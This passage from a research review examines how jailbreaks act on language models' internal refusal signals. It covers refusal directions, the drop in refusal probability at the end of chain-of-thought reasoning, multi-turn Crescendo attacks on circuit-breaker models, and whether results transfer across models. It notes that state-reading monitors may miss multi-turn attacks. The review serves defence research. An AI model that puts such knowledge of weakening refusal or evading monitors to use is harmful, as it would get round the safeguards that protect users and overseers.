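Similar evidence for a shared direction comes from LLaVA 1.5 7B, a model that reads images as well as text. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) computed a direction from refused and jailbroken prompts in this model. Directions from two other datasets lowered attack success on the main one almost as well, to within 1.7 percentage points. A direction from one category of harm also worked on four others. But as with Zhang and colleagues' "jailbreak concept", this is better evidence for a general defence than for a common cause.

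Kumar and Ahuja argue that researchers should explain each successful jailbreak separately, because the same strategy may work differently for requests about violence than for requests about cyberattacks. They cite Zou and colleagues, who found that the model still represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks. Ball and colleagues point out that this work covered only two types of jailbreak in one model. Still, some attacks leave much of the harmfulness signal in place, and averaging over many prompts would hide these cases.

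If many attacks act on the same refusal signal, giving a model several independent signals might make it more robust. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) trains models this way and checks whether prompt attacks suppress all the refusal directions at once. In Llama 3 8B, the sixth to tenth directions had almost no similarity to the model's states on attacked prompts, so they may work differently from the first five, a question the paper leaves for later research.

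### Refusal signals during long reasoning

In a reasoning model, the written chain of thought adds many more positions where a refusal signal could weaken. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, which found attention heads that reduce refusal in such models, also tracked the signal from the prompt to the end of the reasoning. It trained a probe on the final states of 256 examples, then scored every token by the probe's estimated probability of refusal.

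In several models with weak safety training, the score rose early and stayed high for most of the reasoning. It then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, which are a fixed template that ends the reasoning before the answer. The drop was larger in deeper layers. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, which had better safety scores, showed little or no drop.

Cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller and refusals more common. Ablating 3% of the attention heads, chosen because they reduced refusal, brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%. These results suggest that attention carries information from the reasoning to the closing tokens, and that this information makes refusal less likely.

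The probe's high score before the drop could reflect a harmful topic rather than a coming refusal. The refusals it was trained on were answers to harmful requests, while its other examples came from ordinary conversations.

The drop also occurs with plain harmful requests, so it isn't specific to jailbreaks. It resembles the loss that Chowdhury and colleagues found just before the answer in role-play. A model without a drop on plain requests can still be vulnerable, as Qwen3 14B was to the group's role-play frames even with thinking mode on.

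The study then used the size of the drop to choose examples for safety training. The table shows attack success rates (%) for two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which means they were trained on its written reasoning.

| Training examples | JailbreakBench, 8B | JailbreakBench, 7B | WildJailbreak, 8B | WildJailbreak, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 31.2 | 19.0 | 38.0 |
| All, about 40,000 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
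| 5,600 chosen by a language model | 4.0 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| 700 with the largest drops | 5.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Training on the 700 chosen examples worked nearly as well as training on 40,000, which is useful if training is expensive. But the comparison doesn't include 700 random examples, so it's unclear how much the choice of examples mattered. A small amount of any safety training might have a similar effect on these models.

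*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that long stretches of harmless reasoning gradually weaken the refusal signal and draw the model's attention away from the harmful words. Reasoning also seems to make the signal harder to control, since *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that a chain of thought disrupts simple steering of refusal.

Researchers know less about how jailbreaks affect the decision to refuse or comply when a model makes it during reasoning. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) studies how that decision forms but doesn't test jailbreaks directly. Measuring at one position may also not be enough, since *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) found that neither the last position nor an average over the sequence was sufficient to detect jailbreaks reliably.

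### Attacks spread over several turns

In a multi-turn attack, no single message has to contain the harmful request. Crescendo, for example, begins with harmless questions and uses the model's answers to move gradually towards the harmful goal. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, studied this attack in Llama 3 8B and a hardened version of it.

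The hardened version uses circuit breakers, a kind of fine-tuning that disrupts the model's states on harmful content. For harmful examples, it penalises any similarity between the original state $h$ and the new state $h'$:

$$L = \max\big(0,\ \cos(h, h')\big)$$

In earlier tests, circuit breakers had reduced the success rate of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to 3.8% on average. Automated Crescendo attacks succeeded 64.2% of the time on the original model and 54.2% of the time on the model with circuit breakers. The effect depended strongly on the goal, with the rate falling from 55.6% to 7.1% for one weapon-making request but rising from 52.9% to 62.5% for another. The team found the automatic judge unreliable, so they carried out five successful attacks by hand for the detailed analysis.

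Researchers kept the final harmful answer the same and varied how much of the preceding conversation they included. A classifier used the model's internal state to label each token of the answer as harmful or benign. It generally labelled fewer tokens as harmful as the researchers included more turns, and the largest drop usually came with the first extra turn. It labelled many more tokens as harmful when they replaced the conversation with a direct harmful request.

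The words of the answer stay the same in this comparison, so the model's states for a harmful answer depend heavily on what comes before it. But the classifier was trained only on single-turn examples, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that it may be responding to some other difference between those examples and long conversations. Putting an unrelated harmless conversation of the same length before the answer would help to check this.

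When the team put the whole conversation history into one user message, the share of harmful tokens barely changed and the attack generally still worked. Blocking attention to the model's earlier answers raised the share in some cases, including a request about drugs, but made little difference in others. So the earlier answers sometimes help make the final one look harmless, but the user's questions often seem to be enough.

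Chua and colleagues found that under the single-turn attacks DAN and PAIR, the model's internal states while answering resembled those for ordinary harmful content. Under Crescendo, a multi-turn attack, they looked mostly benign. A monitor that reads the model's states as it answers might therefore catch DAN and PAIR but miss Crescendo.

Multi-turn attacks also differ from one another. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) reports that its attack steadily reduced the projection onto the refusal direction in Llama 3 8B, while two other multi-turn attacks left the projection clearly positive.

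When an agent uses tools, the conversation includes its actions and their results as well as its answers. *Jailbreak Context Lingers* (2026) notes that earlier mechanistic studies do not make clear how a jailbreak affects an agent's response to safety feedback during later actions.

### Which models the evidence covers

Most of the detailed evidence comes from open models with about 2 to 14 billion parameters, many of them related. Five of the seven models that Ball and colleagues tested belong to the Llama family, counting the two Vicuna models. Related models may have inherited the same components, as the overlapping safety heads in Llama-2 and Vicuna suggest, so agreement between them is weaker evidence of a general mechanism.

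The role-play results are better evidence on whether models share a mechanism, because they show similar patterns in Llama, Gemma and two generations of Qwen. Bosco and Srinivasan's persona results from models without attention are hard to compare with those from transformers.

Some studies cover only one kind of attack and a few models. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* tested one attack on two 7-billion-parameter models, so it does not show whether safety and continuation heads compete in the same way under optimised suffixes, role-play or multi-turn attacks.

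Kwon compared how well the internal states of four sizes of Qwen, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, predicted whether the model would refuse. From the smallest model to the largest, the area under the curve rose from 0.76 to 0.85 for the best single direction and from 0.84 to 0.94 for a probe that used the whole state. Refusal was therefore easier to predict in larger models, but a single direction still predicted it less well than the whole state.

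Kwon found no direction, layer or head whose removal selectively eliminated refusal. This seems to conflict with the results of Arditi and colleagues, who greatly weakened refusal in 13 models by ablating one direction. The findings may differ because Kwon studied requests with a forced opening, while Arditi and colleagues used plain requests.

Evidence from larger models is less detailed. Arditi and colleagues ablated the refusal direction in models with up to 72 billion parameters, and Kumar and Ahuja explained individual jailbreaks in Gemma 3 27B. Yin and colleagues had to edit many more heads in Llama-3 70B than in the 8-billion-parameter model, so the details can change considerably with size. The most detailed trace described so far for a closed model is Anthropic's, of one jailbreak in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

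Attacks often transfer from one model to another, which could mean the models share a weakness. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) studies Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with up to 70 billion parameters and links transfer to similarity between their internal representations. But two models can represent a prompt similarly even if different attention heads or features control whether each one refuses. To test for a shared mechanism, researchers would need to find the components that the same attack affects in each model and check whether they have the same function.
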